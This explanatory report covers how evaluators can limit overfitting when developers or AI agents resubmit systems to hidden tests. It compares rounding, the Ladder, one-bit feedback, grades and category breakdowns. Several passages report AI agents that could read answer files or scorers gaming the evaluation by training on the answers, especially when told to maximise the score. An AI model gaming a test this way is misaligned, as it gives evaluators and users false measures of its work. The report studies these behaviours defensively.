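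So a rising public score was a poor guide to whether any run had made progress. The result also seemed to depend more on the problem than on the agent. On one of the ten problems, three of the four agents' scores on the private tests fell. An evaluator that tests an agent on a single problem may see either extreme and learn little about the agent in general.

### When the test has eleven tasks

In the 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge, human developers submitted AI agents built to answer questions about the maintenance of industrial equipment. Teams improved the agent's planning in one track and how it carried out a given plan in the other, and could make up to 50 attempts. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika et al., 2026) compares scores on the 11 tasks used during the competition with scores on 11 related tasks held back until the end.

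| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average score during the competition | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| Average score on the held-back tasks | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation between the two | 0.69 | −0.13 |

With only 13 teams, a rough 95% interval for the correlation between execution scores and performance on the held-back tasks runs from about −0.6 to +0.5. That is too wide to support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that the scores carried no information about that performance. A test of 11 tasks is also imprecise, with a standard error of 15 points at a score of 55%. The leading execution team solved 8 tasks during the competition and 5 of the held-back ones, a fall of 27 points that chance could easily produce.

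Overfitting is also a poor explanation for the execution results, because it should have lowered the average, which fell by only 1.4 points. Sampling error can reorder a ranking without changing the average. The planning average fell by 11.3 points, a little over one task per team. Some of that drop is probably selection, since the organisers took each team's best-scoring submission. Adaptation and harder tasks may also have contributed. The highest planning score on the public leaderboard was eight tasks out of 11. A program equivalent to the unmodified starter template also reached that score, so teams that wrote prompts twelve times as long scored no higher.

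We also can't tell from the challenge which level of detail does harm, because Patel and colleagues give two accounts of the feedback. In one, teams received only total scores, and in the other they also received pass or fail marks on six criteria for each task.

### Overfitting or a bad yardstick?

Earlier researchers had noticed that AI agents competing in old Kaggle competitions improved for some hours and then got worse on the final test, which the researchers blamed on overfitting. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) suspected that unreliable scores were the cause instead. In those earlier systems, the agent split the data itself, ran its own scoring code and reported its own result. A lucky split could make a weak program look strong. A bug could produce a perfect score, and the agent would then spend the rest of the run building on a broken program.

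To test this, they ran their own agent on 30 competitions under both arrangements. In the new arrangement, they set aside a tenth of the labelled data to guide the search and another tenth to choose the final program. A separate process scored every program on the same items, and the agent saw the score but not the answers. The table gives the agent's average position on the competition leaderboards as a percentile, where 100 means first place. The standard errors are about 4 points.

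| Who scored the programs | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, on data it divided itself | 43 | 57 | 56 |
| A separate process, on fixed hidden items | 60 | 72 | 76 |

The agent stopped improving after a day when it used its own scoring, but continued to improve when fixed hidden items were used. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then compared choosing the final program by its scores on the items that had guided the search with choosing it by its scores on the untouched tenth. The two methods did almost equally well. If the agent had badly overfitted to the search items, choosing by those scores should have picked worse programs.

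This is good evidence that an agent can use exact scores for three days and still make real progress. It is weaker evidence that noise caused the earlier decline, because the new arrangement kept the items fixed, hid the answers, took scoring away from the agent and separated the final choice from the search all at once. Hiding the answers would also have prevented the kind of exploitation that Chen and colleagues observed, which is not noise.

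The leaderboard positions show that the programs improved, but not how much the search scores overstated the improvement, which an evaluator also needs to know. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

### Telling the mild cases from the severe ones

Access to the answers or the scoring code matters most in this evidence. The Kaggle speech competition's public score stayed accurate to about a point even though the competition gave out more than seven scores per item, while Chen and colleagues' agents made their public score worthless in only a few rounds on 200 items. Access to the evaluator's code had a similar but milder effect on the signal-processing programs in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, which lost most of their average gain on new cases. If a developer's agent can read the answer file or edit the scorer, the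 evaluator should discard the score. A sudden jump to a perfect result is a good reason to check for such access.

When the developer sees only scores, the next factor to consider is test size. In the Kaggle study, overfitting was typically under one point, mostly on tests with thousands of items. The exceptions included a test with 90 items and one with seven independent subjects. An evaluator should measure test size by the number of independent items, so 500 questions about ten documents may be closer to ten items than to 500.

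In theory, overfitting depends heavily on the number of submissions, but the field evidence for this is surprisingly weak. CIFAR-10 takes little compute and probably went through far more tuning than ImageNet, yet *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* found no more overfitting on it. One likely reason is that the submissions came from thousands of people. A Kaggle team could see its rivals' scores but not their predictions, so nobody had the full record that an attack needs. An automated agent has the full record of its own attempts, so 100 submissions from one agent may cause more overfitting than 100 from 50 teams. Nobody has tested this directly, and until someone does, the worst-case bounds remain a better guide for agents than Kaggle's history.

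Instructions to maximise the score made exploitation much more common in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but only in an environment where the answers were available. There is no comparable evidence for agents that see only scores. An evolutionary agent will optimise for the score whatever its instructions say, because its search procedure keeps the versions that score highest. The evaluator should therefore ask both what the developer told the agent to do and how the agent chooses which version to keep.

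| Developer and test | What to expect |
|---|---|
| People who see only scores, thousands of independent items | Usually less than a point of overfitting |
| Anyone who sees only scores, a hundred items or fewer | Several points of luck and an unreliable ranking |
| An agent searching on exact scores from a fixed hidden test | Often real progress, but some runs that get worse on fresh items |
| An agent that can read the answers or the scoring code | A score that may mean nothing |

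The third row is the hardest for an evaluator to apply because its two main studies reached different results. Hambardzumyan and colleagues averaged over 30 competitions and found steady improvement, while Pelleriti and colleagues looked at single runs and found that nearly a third had got worse. Both can be true, since an average can rise while individual runs fall. But an evaluator usually has to judge one system from one developer, so it should plan for the possibility that this system got worse and keep some fresh items to check.

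## Choosing the precision of the overall score

An evaluator can report the same overall score in several ways, each of which gives a returning developer a different amount of information. The table compares six of these ways.

| Report | What the developer learns | What the evaluator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | Every net gain or loss, including those due to luck | Most of its protection against overfitting |
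| Rounded score | Changes larger than the rounding step | Very little, but it gains little protection either |
| Score with random noise | Roughly how good the system is | The ability to give one system the same score twice |
| Grade | Which broad band the system falls in | Any way to show progress within a band |
| Ladder | The size of each clear improvement on the best so far | Any way to show small gains or setbacks |
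| One bit | Whether this version beats the best so far | Any way to show how good the system is |

### Rounding to match the test

An evaluator can use the standard error to decide which digits of the score are worth reporting. Rounding to the nearest multiple of a step h adds an error with a typical size of h/√12, or about 0.29h. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared sampling and rounding errors. It is 4% larger than the sampling error alone when the step is one standard error, 15% larger when the step is two, and 53% larger when the step is four. A reasonable rule is therefore to pick a convenient step between one and two standard errors.

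| Independent items | Standard error at 70% | Rounding step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points | 5 points |
| 300 | 2.6 points | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 2 points |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 1 point |

For example, a score of 87.63% on 1,000 items has a standard error of 1.0 points, so the evaluator could report 88%. On 100 items, the standard error is 3.3 points, so the evaluator could report 90%.

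This rule suits a reader who wants to know how good one system is. A developer comparing two versions on the same items can measure the difference more precisely, because they share many of their errors. If the versions differ in correctness on 10% of 1,000 items, the standard error of the difference is about 1.0 points, whereas it would be 2.0 points if their errors were independent. Rounding to the nearest 2 points will therefore hide some real progress.

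Rounding the score gives the evaluator little protection against overfitting. Blum and Hardt's boosting attack still works when each score is off by up to 1/√n, where n is the number of test items, and rounding moves a score by at most half a step. The attack would therefore still work with any step up to 2/√n, which is at least four standard errors, or about 6 percentage points on 1,000 items. Rounding keeps readers from taking noise seriously, but an evaluator worried about overfitting has to limit how often the developer receives a new score.

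### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to do this. The evaluator chooses a margin, η, before the first submission and then follows four steps.

1. Report the first submission's score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
2. Score each later submission without releasing the result.
3. If the new score exceeds the last reported score by more than η, report it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
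4. Otherwise, repeat the last reported score.

This table shows the Ladder with a margin of 2 points, applied to six invented scores on a 1,000-item test. The last column shows what a one-bit rule with no margin would report.

| Submission | Exact score | Score to beat | Ladder reports | New best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.3 | None | 62 | Yes |
| 2 | 62.4 | 64 | 62 | Yes |
| 3 | 64.1 | 64 | 64 | Yes |
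| 4 | 62.8 | 66 | 64 | No |
| 5 | 65.9 | 66 | 64 | Yes |
| 6 | 68.2 | 66 | 68 | Yes |

The developer receives three different numbers instead of six. It sees 64 after both the fourth and fifth submissions, although the fourth was 1.3 points worse than the best so far and the fifth was 1.8 points better. A developer that discards every change without a visible gain would discard the fifth version. Rounding can also increase the gain a submission needs. The Ladder reported the first score of 61.3 as 62, so the second submission needed more than 64, a gain of over 2.7 points.

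The protection comes from how rarely the reported score can change. The score never falls, and it rises by at least the margin each time, so with a margin of 5 points it can rise at most 20 times, however many submissions the developer makes. After k submissions, there are at most (k + 20 choose 20) possible sequences of reports. Using that number in the counting bound for 1,000 items gives the following limits on error.

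| Submissions | Rounded to the nearest 5 points | Ladder with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 points | 12 points |
| 1,000 | No guarantee | 22 points |

The Ladder's reported score can miss the best system's true ability by up to another 5 points, because it leaves out improvements smaller than the margin. A narrower margin reduces this error but allows more releases. When Blum and Hardt balance these two effects, the total error is at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). Ignoring the logarithm, halving this bound takes eight times as many items, whereas halving an ordinary standard error takes four times as many. They also prove that no rule can guarantee an error below order √(ln(k)/n), even when the developer fixes its systems in advance.

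These guarantees depend on the evaluator knowing which submissions come from the same developer. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant holds M accounts, the Ladder needs M times as many items to keep the same accuracy, ignoring logarithmic factors. An evaluator should therefore run a single Ladder for a company, its subsidiaries and any contractors working on the same system.

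### Letting the data set the margin

A fixed margin can be too wide near the end of a project, when real gains are small. In the parameter-free version of the Ladder, the evaluator recalculates the margin for every submission. It computes the difference between the new version and the best so far on each item, takes the standard deviation s of those differences, and releases the new score if the gain exceeds s/√n. This threshold is one standard error of the difference, so a version no better than the current best would pass by luck about 15% of the time.

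In the six-score example, suppose that each new version and the best version so far differ in correctness on 10% of items. The margin would be 1.0 points, and the evaluator would release every score except the fourth. The developer would learn of the 1.8-point gain that the fixed margin hid, but the evaluator would reveal more about the hidden test set.

The parameter-free version reports scores to the nearest 1/n. Blum and Hardt explain that this fine rounding matters less than the margin, because the extra digits only multiply the information in each release by a constant, while the margin determines how many releases there are. They call their significance test a heuristic because it assumes the developer didn't use earlier scores to design the new submission, and their proof covers only the fixed margin. In their simulation of the boosting attack, though, the parameter-free version's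 error was no larger than luck would produce in the best of the same number of random guesses.

Blum and Hardt also tested the parameter-free Ladder on real submissions from a Kaggle competition to predict photograph quality. Two hundred teams had made 1,785 usable submissions, which Kaggle scored on 3,600 public items and 8,400 private ones. The researchers recalculated both leaderboards as if Kaggle had used the Ladder. Within the top ten, sixth and eighth place swapped on the private leaderboard, and fifth, sixth and seventh place changed order on the public one. Most of these systems' scores were too close to distinguish reliably anyway. When the researchers compared the public leader with each of the next nine submissions on the private items, only the eighth and ninth differed significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons.

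So the Ladder can rank finished systems about as well as exact scores can. The test is weaker evidence about how the Ladder affects development, because the contestants had built their systems using Kaggle's ordinary scores, and nobody knows what they would have built with the Ladder's sparser reports. The competition also showed little overfitting, so it couldn't show much about how well the Ladder prevents it.

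### When the Ladder needs noise

On a small test, a developer can learn a lot from each new score the Ladder reports. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this with a prediction task in which the developer has hundreds of measurements for each person. The developer submits a simple model for each measurement and keeps the last measurement that improved the reported score. It then tries adding each of the others in turn, and again keeps the last one that helped.

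In one simulation, the researchers generated 1,000 measurements for 120 people and used about 40 of them for the leaderboard. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the Ladder reported an error of around 0.4, on a scale where always guessing the average scores about 1. No measurement had any real connection to the answers, so the expected error on new people was still close to 1.

Few AI evaluators would accept 10,000 submissions, but an agent could use the same procedure on a smaller scale. It might add one instruction at a time to a system's prompt and keep each one that raised the reported score.

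Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose LadderBoot, which uses the Ladder's test for improvement but releases a less exact score. The evaluator draws as many items as the hidden test set contains, at random and allowing repeats. It scores the best system on b such samples and reports the average. This adds noise that is typically about one standard error divided by √b. For a score of 70% on 100 items, ten samples would add about 1.4 points of noise.

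In simulated data, ten resamples hid the improvements, while 100 or 1,000 left them easy to spot. In experiments with the brain scans of 628 people, LadderBoot overfitted less than the Ladder at all nine combinations of settings tested. But a developer can submit the same model many times and average away the noise, so the evaluator also has to reject near-identical submissions and limit the total number. The researchers have no formula for that limit, but suggest that organisers attack their own leaderboard before opening it and then allow far fewer submissions than the attack needed.

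*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) proves an error bound for a noisy version of the Ladder, called the Shaky Ladder. The evaluator adds random amounts to both the new score and the score it has to beat. If the submission passes, the evaluator adds a fresh random amount to the score it releases. With n test items, the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n^0.4, compared with 1/n^(1/3) for the original Ladder, so halving it takes about 5.7 times as many items instead of eight.

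Hardt also proves that this improvement requires some inaccuracy. A rule whose released scores usually stay within 1/(2√n) of the exact ones can't beat the original rate. A developer who already knows the answers to some easy items can exploit such a rule by getting those items wrong at first, then correcting a few in each submission. Even a mediocre set of guesses on the other items then clears the margin and earns a new score.

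The better rate is of little use on a test of ordinary size. For 20 submissions, 1,000 items and a 5% risk of failure, the settings in Hardt's proof would require a margin of 106 points on a 100-point scale. He warns that he chose them to prove the theorem, not for practical use. In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n largely stopped a majority-vote attack. That standard deviation is 9.5 points on 1,000 items, enough to obscure most of what a developer wants to know, but only 3 points on 10,000. An evaluator with a small test will usually do better to limit submissions than to add that much noise.

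### Replacing the score with one bit

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on precision. The researchers gave AI agents, all running Claude Opus, eight machine-learning tasks that included image classification, predicting income from census data and training a small language model. The agents repeatedly changed a training program, trained a model and submitted it for scoring on a hidden test set. In some runs they received the numerical score. In others they learned only whether the model had beaten the best one so far, by any amount. The researchers also scored the models on fresh items without showing the agents the results.

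On all eight tasks, agents with one-bit feedback did as well on the fresh items as agents with numerical scores, or slightly better. Each condition had only three runs per task, so a small drop in performance could have gone unnoticed. But the agents clearly did not need to know the size of each gain to find good models. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between quite different approaches, where the better one was obvious.

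One-bit feedback also allowed a useful guarantee. The researchers ended the run after 50 submissions or seven improvements, whichever came first. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the seventh improvement depends only on which six of the other 49 submissions also set a new best. There are about 14 million possibilities, far fewer than the 2⁵⁰ sequences that 50 unrestricted yes-or-no answers allow. On 5,000 items, the counting bound is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 points for the seventh, compared with 6.2 points without the limit on improvements.

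A more exact calculation gives narrower intervals when accuracy is far from 50%. The researchers applied it to the five classification tasks, and the table shows the final results for them.

| Task | Hidden items | Final score | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.2 points |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.0 points |
| Synthetic gene data | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.1 points |
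| SST-2 (sentiment of text) | 20,000 | 94.3% | 1.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 2.5 points |

The margins ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 points across all the improvements in these runs. The gaps between scores on the hidden and fresh items ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points, within the guarantee in all five cases. The guarantee holds only if the evaluator fixes both budgets before the first submission.

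### Could another agent repeat the result from a few words?

Bertran and colleagues think agents overfit so little because their successful strategies are simple. To test this, they had one agent summarise a strategy in at most 32 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and gave the summary to a new agent. The new agent could see the training data but not the hidden test set or the first agent's program. A strategy that depended on peculiarities of the hidden items would be hard to pass on in so few words.

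The researchers took 41 models that had each set a new best under numerical scoring. In 38 cases, the new agent's model scored within 5% of the original or beat it. All three failures were on the image tasks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In a separate demonstration, they shortened the description of a language model with about 30 unusual design choices. Performance held up when the description was 16 tokens long but fell sharply at 8.

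The 5% threshold makes this test easy to pass on some tasks. On SST-2, agents given a blank description averaged 91.1% on fresh items, which is within 5% of the 94.3% that the one-bit agent reached. On the census task, the figures were 79.2% and 81.9%, also within 5%. A match on either task is therefore weak evidence that the description conveyed the strategy. Success on the gene task is better evidence, because agents given a blank description reached only 62% there, compared with 75% for the one-bit agent.

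The researchers then tried to make the agents overfit. They gave them the hidden items and answers, told them to maximise the score on those items above all else, and shrank several of the test sets or added wrong labels to them. At 38 of 102 improvements, the score on the hidden items was more than 10% better than on fresh ones. The agents had mostly trained on the answers, much as Chen and colleagues' agents did in the Kaggle experiments.

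New agents given 128-token descriptions reproduced none of those 38 inflated scores and all but 6 of the other 64 improvements. Failure to reproduce a result was therefore a good warning sign of overfitting, at least when it was this blatant. These runs don't show what happens when an agent sees only scores but tries hard to exploit them, because the researchers changed the agents' access and instructions at the same time.

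### From research agents to outside evaluators

The one-bit result shows that withholding the numerical score can hinder a developer very little. It doesn't show how much overfitting one-bit feedback prevents, because agents that saw numerical scores didn't noticeably overfit either. Each task had at least 5,000 hidden items, so the scores contained little random variation for the agents to exploit.

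Unlike many developers, each agent also had its own training data for the task, from 20,000 examples for the gene data to 1.28 million for ImageNet. An agent could set some of these examples aside and measure its progress in as much detail as it liked, using the evaluator's answer only as a check. A company whose chatbot goes through an outside safety test may have no examples from the same source as the test, so the evaluator's report could be its only measurement. An evaluator that wants to use one-bit feedback should also release a practice set.

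A one-bit score, which shows only which of two versions did better, is least informative late in development. If the versions are equally good, the result is close to random, and the developer may spend weeks building on a version that won by luck. The score also doesn't show whether the best version is good enough to deploy.

The evaluator can fix that last problem by releasing the final version's score once the developer has agreed to make no more submissions. This doesn't weaken the statistical guarantee, which already covers every system that the one-bit answers could have led to. If the developer later submits a new version, the released score counts as another report.

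A smaller budget makes the method usable on ordinary tests. With Bertran and colleagues' budget of 50 submissions and seven improvements, the counting bound would be 10.5 points on 1,000 items and 23 points on 200 items. Suppose instead that an evaluator has 300 items and allows ten submissions and three improvements.

| Feedback on 300 items | Counting bound |
|---|---|
| One submission, no earlier feedback | 8 points |
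| Ten submissions, one-bit answers, at most three improvements | 12 points |
| Ten submissions, exact scores | 32 points |

For a test of this size, or whenever an automated agent makes the submissions, one-bit answers followed by a final rounded score are a sensible default. People submitting a few versions to a test with thousands of independent items can receive a rounded score each time, since the Kaggle evidence suggests they will overfit by less than a point. The Ladder suits cases in between, where the developer needs to know the size of its gains and the test is large enough to measure them.

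### Grades and their boundaries

Grades are easier to explain to customers and regulators than a rule about successive improvements. One example of grades in practice is AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark run by MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The test covers 12 kinds of hazard, and MLCommons lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private prompts for each language. MLCommons still describes the safety test as version 1.0, with results available in English and French, but insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) numbers the French edition 1.1. A separate test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a system's safeguards) is a draft numbered 0.5.

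MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that the practice prompts help developers improve their systems, while the hidden ones help prevent overfitting. Developers can score their systems on the practice prompts as often and as precisely as they like, though MLCommons requires them to label those results as unofficial. The practice prompts are therefore somewhat like the training data that Bertran and colleagues' agents had.

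The official result is a grade for the whole test and one for each hazard. Under MLCommons' rules, all but the top grade depend on how the system compares with a reference model, which MLCommons constructs from two of the safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Suppose, for illustration, the reference model gives unsafe responses to 240 of the 12,000 private prompts, or 2%.

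| Grade | Unsafe responses compared with the reference | Number in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | More than 720 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | 361 to 720 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many | 120 to 360 |
| Very Good | Less than half as many | 12 to 119 |
| Excellent | Below 0.1% of all responses | Fewer than 12 |

A developer could cut its unsafe responses by almost two-thirds, from 355 to 125, and still be rated Good. Another could go from 121 to 119 and move up to Very Good, although a drop of two could easily be luck because the standard error near that boundary is about 11 responses.

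The problem is worse near the top of the scale, where a system could cut its unsafe responses from 119 to 12 without changing its grade. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system earned an Excellent on version 1.0 of the safety test or on the jailbreak draft. A developer whose system already has a Very Good may therefore do a great deal of further work without earning a higher grade.

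Because MLCommons compares systems with a reference model, an unchanged system could drop a grade if the reference were replaced with a safer one. MLCommons deals with this by allowing comparisons only between official results from the same version and language.

A grade can also make the measurement behind it look more certain than it is. AILuminate uses other AI models to judge whether responses are unsafe, and adding prompts doesn't reduce their error rate. MLCommons says the error rates for the jailbreak draft are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

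Like a pass mark, a grade reveals most when the system is close to a boundary. Changing a few responses can then flip the result, so the developer can learn from repeated submissions which small changes helped on the hidden prompts. The evaluator's measurement is also least able to justify a difference in grade near a boundary.

An evaluator can reduce both problems by putting a buffer around each boundary. In the example, sampling error in the reference model's result makes the boundary at 120 uncertain by about 8 responses. Combined with the sampling error of 11 in the developer's result, this gives a standard error of about 13. The evaluator could report any system with roughly 95 to 145 unsafe responses as "borderline between Good and Very Good". If a developer returns with new versions, the evaluator could instead apply the Ladder's margin to grades, keeping the old grade until a version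 passes the boundary by two standard errors.

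## Deciding whether to break the score down by category

A breakdown gives a separate score for each task, category or criterion. Users want one because they care about different tasks, and developers want one because it shows where a system is weak. But it also gives developers who resubmit a system much more information to fit to than an overall score does.

### What an overall score hides

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. They sorted the prompts into 53 categories and compared each category's model ranking with the overall ranking. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for questions about servers and storage, but only 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models ranked in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Another model, minimax-m1, ranked 19th overall and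 first in mathematics.

About 30% of the prompts were about programming, so someone choosing a model to teach history can't rely much on the overall ranking. Jung and colleagues built a prototype that lets users pick categories, weight each one and see how the ranking changes.

Developers can use a breakdown to decide what to work on. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of one benchmark's questions on combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those on trigonometry in geometric figures. The paper's program groups test items by skill and lists the skills on which a model does badly. Training data aimed at the listed weaknesses raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as data aimed at mathematics in general. Developers can run the program on a practice set, but only the evaluator can run it on a hidden set, because it needs the result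 on every item.

A breakdown matters less for a system that does about equally well in every category. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes a measure of this evenness, called Harmony, which an evaluator could check before deciding whether an average is a fair summary.

### The error in a 50-item category

The evaluator should first check that each category has enough items to be worth reporting. For a system with a true ability of 70%, the standard error on 50 items is √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or 6.5 points. If the system gets 35 of the 50 right, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 56% to 81%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends this interval, among other methods, for small tests. If a system gets all 50 right, the usual standard error is zero, but the Wilson interval still extends down to 93%.

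Comparing two categories is harder, because both scores contain error. Suppose a 500-item test has ten categories of 50 items, and a system's true ability is 70% in every one. On average, its lowest category score will be about 60% and its highest about 80%, so the developer will see a weakness and a strength where neither exists. If the developer then works on the lowest-scoring category and retests the system on new items, that score will rise by about 10 points on average even if the work had no effect.

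| Items in each category | Standard error at 70% | Gap between two categories needed to rule out chance (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.2 points | 25 points |
| 50 | 6.5 points | 18 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 13 points |
| 200 | 3.2 points | 9 points |
| 400 | 2.3 points | 6 points |

The last column applies to two categories chosen in advance. A developer who looks for the largest gap among ten categories needs a bigger gap than the column lists.

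Small categories are common. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* reported in 2025 that LiveBench, a general test of language models, averaged 55 examples per task, and that some of the 23 categories in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had fewer than three problems. Reweighting can also raise the standard error of the total, which on the ten-category test goes from 2.0 to 3.4 points when a user puts half the weight on one category and spreads the rest evenly.

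### Several ways to be the best

Allouah and Duchi study reused tests whose categories users can weight differently. In each round of their weighted leaderboard problem, the developer submits a system and a user chooses category weights that add up to 1. The evaluator then reports the best weighted score of any system submitted so far. The reported score must be close to the best true score in every round, even though the developer and the user can both react to earlier reports. If everyone uses the same weights, this is the ordinary leaderboard problem for which Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder.

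Their example has two criteria and three systems, shown here as accuracies instead of error rates.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Equal weights | All weight on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Second | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Third | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% |

With equal weights, the second system beats the first by 10 points and the third doesn't set a record. An evaluator that tracks only this weighting doesn't have to reveal anything about the third system. But for a user who cares only about task 2, the third system is the best by 30 points, so an evaluator that also tracks this user's weighting has to report its score.

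When categories are combined using a single weighting, records become rare as the best score rises, so a developer doesn't learn how lucky most submissions were. Using many weightings lets the developer keep submitting systems that each set a record under a different weighting, and learn how lucky each one was.

Allouah and Duchi measure this opportunity by frontier capacity, the largest number of systems that can take the lead in turn, each by at least a set margin under some weighting the evaluator allows. With a 10-point margin, the capacity is 11 for one overall score and 51 for five categories when each user looks at only one. If users can mix categories freely, the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of categories. For a simulation with 36 criteria, the researchers constructed 4,096 sets of scores, each of which takes the lead by about 2 points under its own weighting. With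 one overall score, only about 50 systems could take the lead in turn by that margin.

### How many items the test needs

The main theorem gives the test size needed for k submissions when users can choose any weighting. If the number of categories is fixed, the number of items per category grows like log k, as it does with one score. Once the number of categories reaches some constant times log k, the number of items grows like √k. Between these two cases, adaptive reuse requires exponentially more items as the number of categories grows.

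For 10,000 submissions, the natural logarithm of k is only 9.2, so it may not take many categories to cause problems. But the theorem doesn't specify the constant, so an evaluator can't use it to decide whether five categories are safe.

The √k comes from the general limits on adaptive scoring. In the proof, the developer gives each submission category scores that make it the best under its own weighting, then shifts those scores by a small, unknown amount that the developer wants to measure. Because the submission ranks first under that weighting, the evaluator has to report a figure that reveals the shift. The evaluator therefore measures something new for every submission, and Steinke and Ullman proved that this takes on the order of √k items.

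Withholding the numbers doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the evaluator names only the best system under the requested weighting. The developer can submit the system it wants to measure together with one of known ability, both designed to beat everything submitted earlier. The one the evaluator names is the better of the two. By repeating this with different known abilities, the developer halves the range of uncertainty each time. The √k result also holds when the evaluator fixes a different weighting for each round before the first submission, so announcing a long list of weightings in advance doesn't help.

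### The attack on four benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi tested the weakness on archived results from four language-model benchmarks. One was an October 2024 snapshot of LiveBench, whose categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, instruction following and data analysis, according to *LiveBench* (2024). For each benchmark, they set aside some items and used them to choose two models with different strengths. Each submission was a router, a random rule for choosing between the two models. The archives already held both models' scores on every item, so they could score thousands of routers without running a model.

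They then compared two kinds of restricted feedback. With one score, the evaluator released a router's overall score only if it beat the best so far, and the attacker kept the routers whose scores were released. With breakdowns, the evaluator released a router's category scores unless an earlier submission had done at least as well in every category and better in at least one. Of the routers whose scores were released, the attacker kept those whose overall score beat the average of the two models. In both cases, the attacker's final submission was a majority vote of the routers it had kept, and it used feedback only for this submission.

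The researchers ran each attack 250 times, each time splitting the remaining items differently into a reused test set and a held-out set. Each run made 2,048 submissions to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the others.

| Benchmark | Categories | Reused items | Score gap, breakdowns | Score gap, one score | False winners, breakdowns | False winners, one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
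| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100.0% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The score gap is the largest difference during a run between the best published overall score and the best score on the held-out items. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, that only a tenth of runs exceeded. A false winner is a final router that ranked first against the benchmark's real models on the reused items but not on the held-out ones. No run's final router ranked first on the held-out items.

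The number of releases explains much of the difference. On HELM Lite, the evaluator released breakdowns for an average of 12,964 routers per run, about 40% of those submitted. When it disclosed only the overall score, it released scores for just two routers across all 250 runs. With ten categories, a mediocre router often does something slightly better than every earlier submission, but it almost never beats them all on the overall score.

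The attacker only averaged the category scores to recover each router's overall score, and didn't use them to find weak spots. An evaluator that reports an exact overall score after every submission therefore already gives this attacker everything it needs, even without a breakdown. The experiment is a warning to evaluators who assume they can safely add categories to a rule like the Ladder.

The false-winner rates also depend on the competing models. The Open LLM comparison had only seven real models, so first place was easier to reach there than on HELM Capabilities, which had 68. Few evaluators would accept 32,768 submissions, but the false-winner rates with category breakdowns rose quickly and levelled off before the submissions ran out.

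### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi's Frontier Ladder extends the Ladder to several categories. The evaluator keeps a list of the breakdowns it has released and follows three steps for each new submission.

1. Find the weighting under which the submission improves most on the best released system.
2. Add noise to that improvement and compare it with a set margin.
3. If it clears the margin, release the submission's breakdown with noise added to each category score. Otherwise release nothing new.

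The evaluator has to consider every allowed weighting, including those nobody has requested yet. Suppose one system gets everything right on task 1 and everything wrong on task 2, and the next system does the reverse. A user interested only in task 1 would see no improvement in the second system. But an evaluator that discarded the second system for that reason would have nothing good to report when the next user asked about task 2.

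The method achieves log k growth for a fixed number of categories because the number of releases can't exceed the frontier capacity. But its guarantee needs an enormous test. For five categories of 1,000 items each, 20 submissions, a 10-point error and a 5% risk, the formula in the proof would add noise with a standard deviation more than 80 times the width of the whole scale. The researchers ask whether a simpler method could work at realistic test sizes.

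Evaluators can easily require a minimum improvement without adding the noise, and Allouah and Duchi tried this on the same benchmarks. On HELM Capabilities, they required each submission to beat all earlier ones by more than half a point under some weighting. The false-winner rate fell from 93.2% to 66.8% with breakdowns, and from 56.0% to 8.4% with a single score. The same margin protects less against false winners when scores are broken down, because a lucky submission has more chances to clear it.

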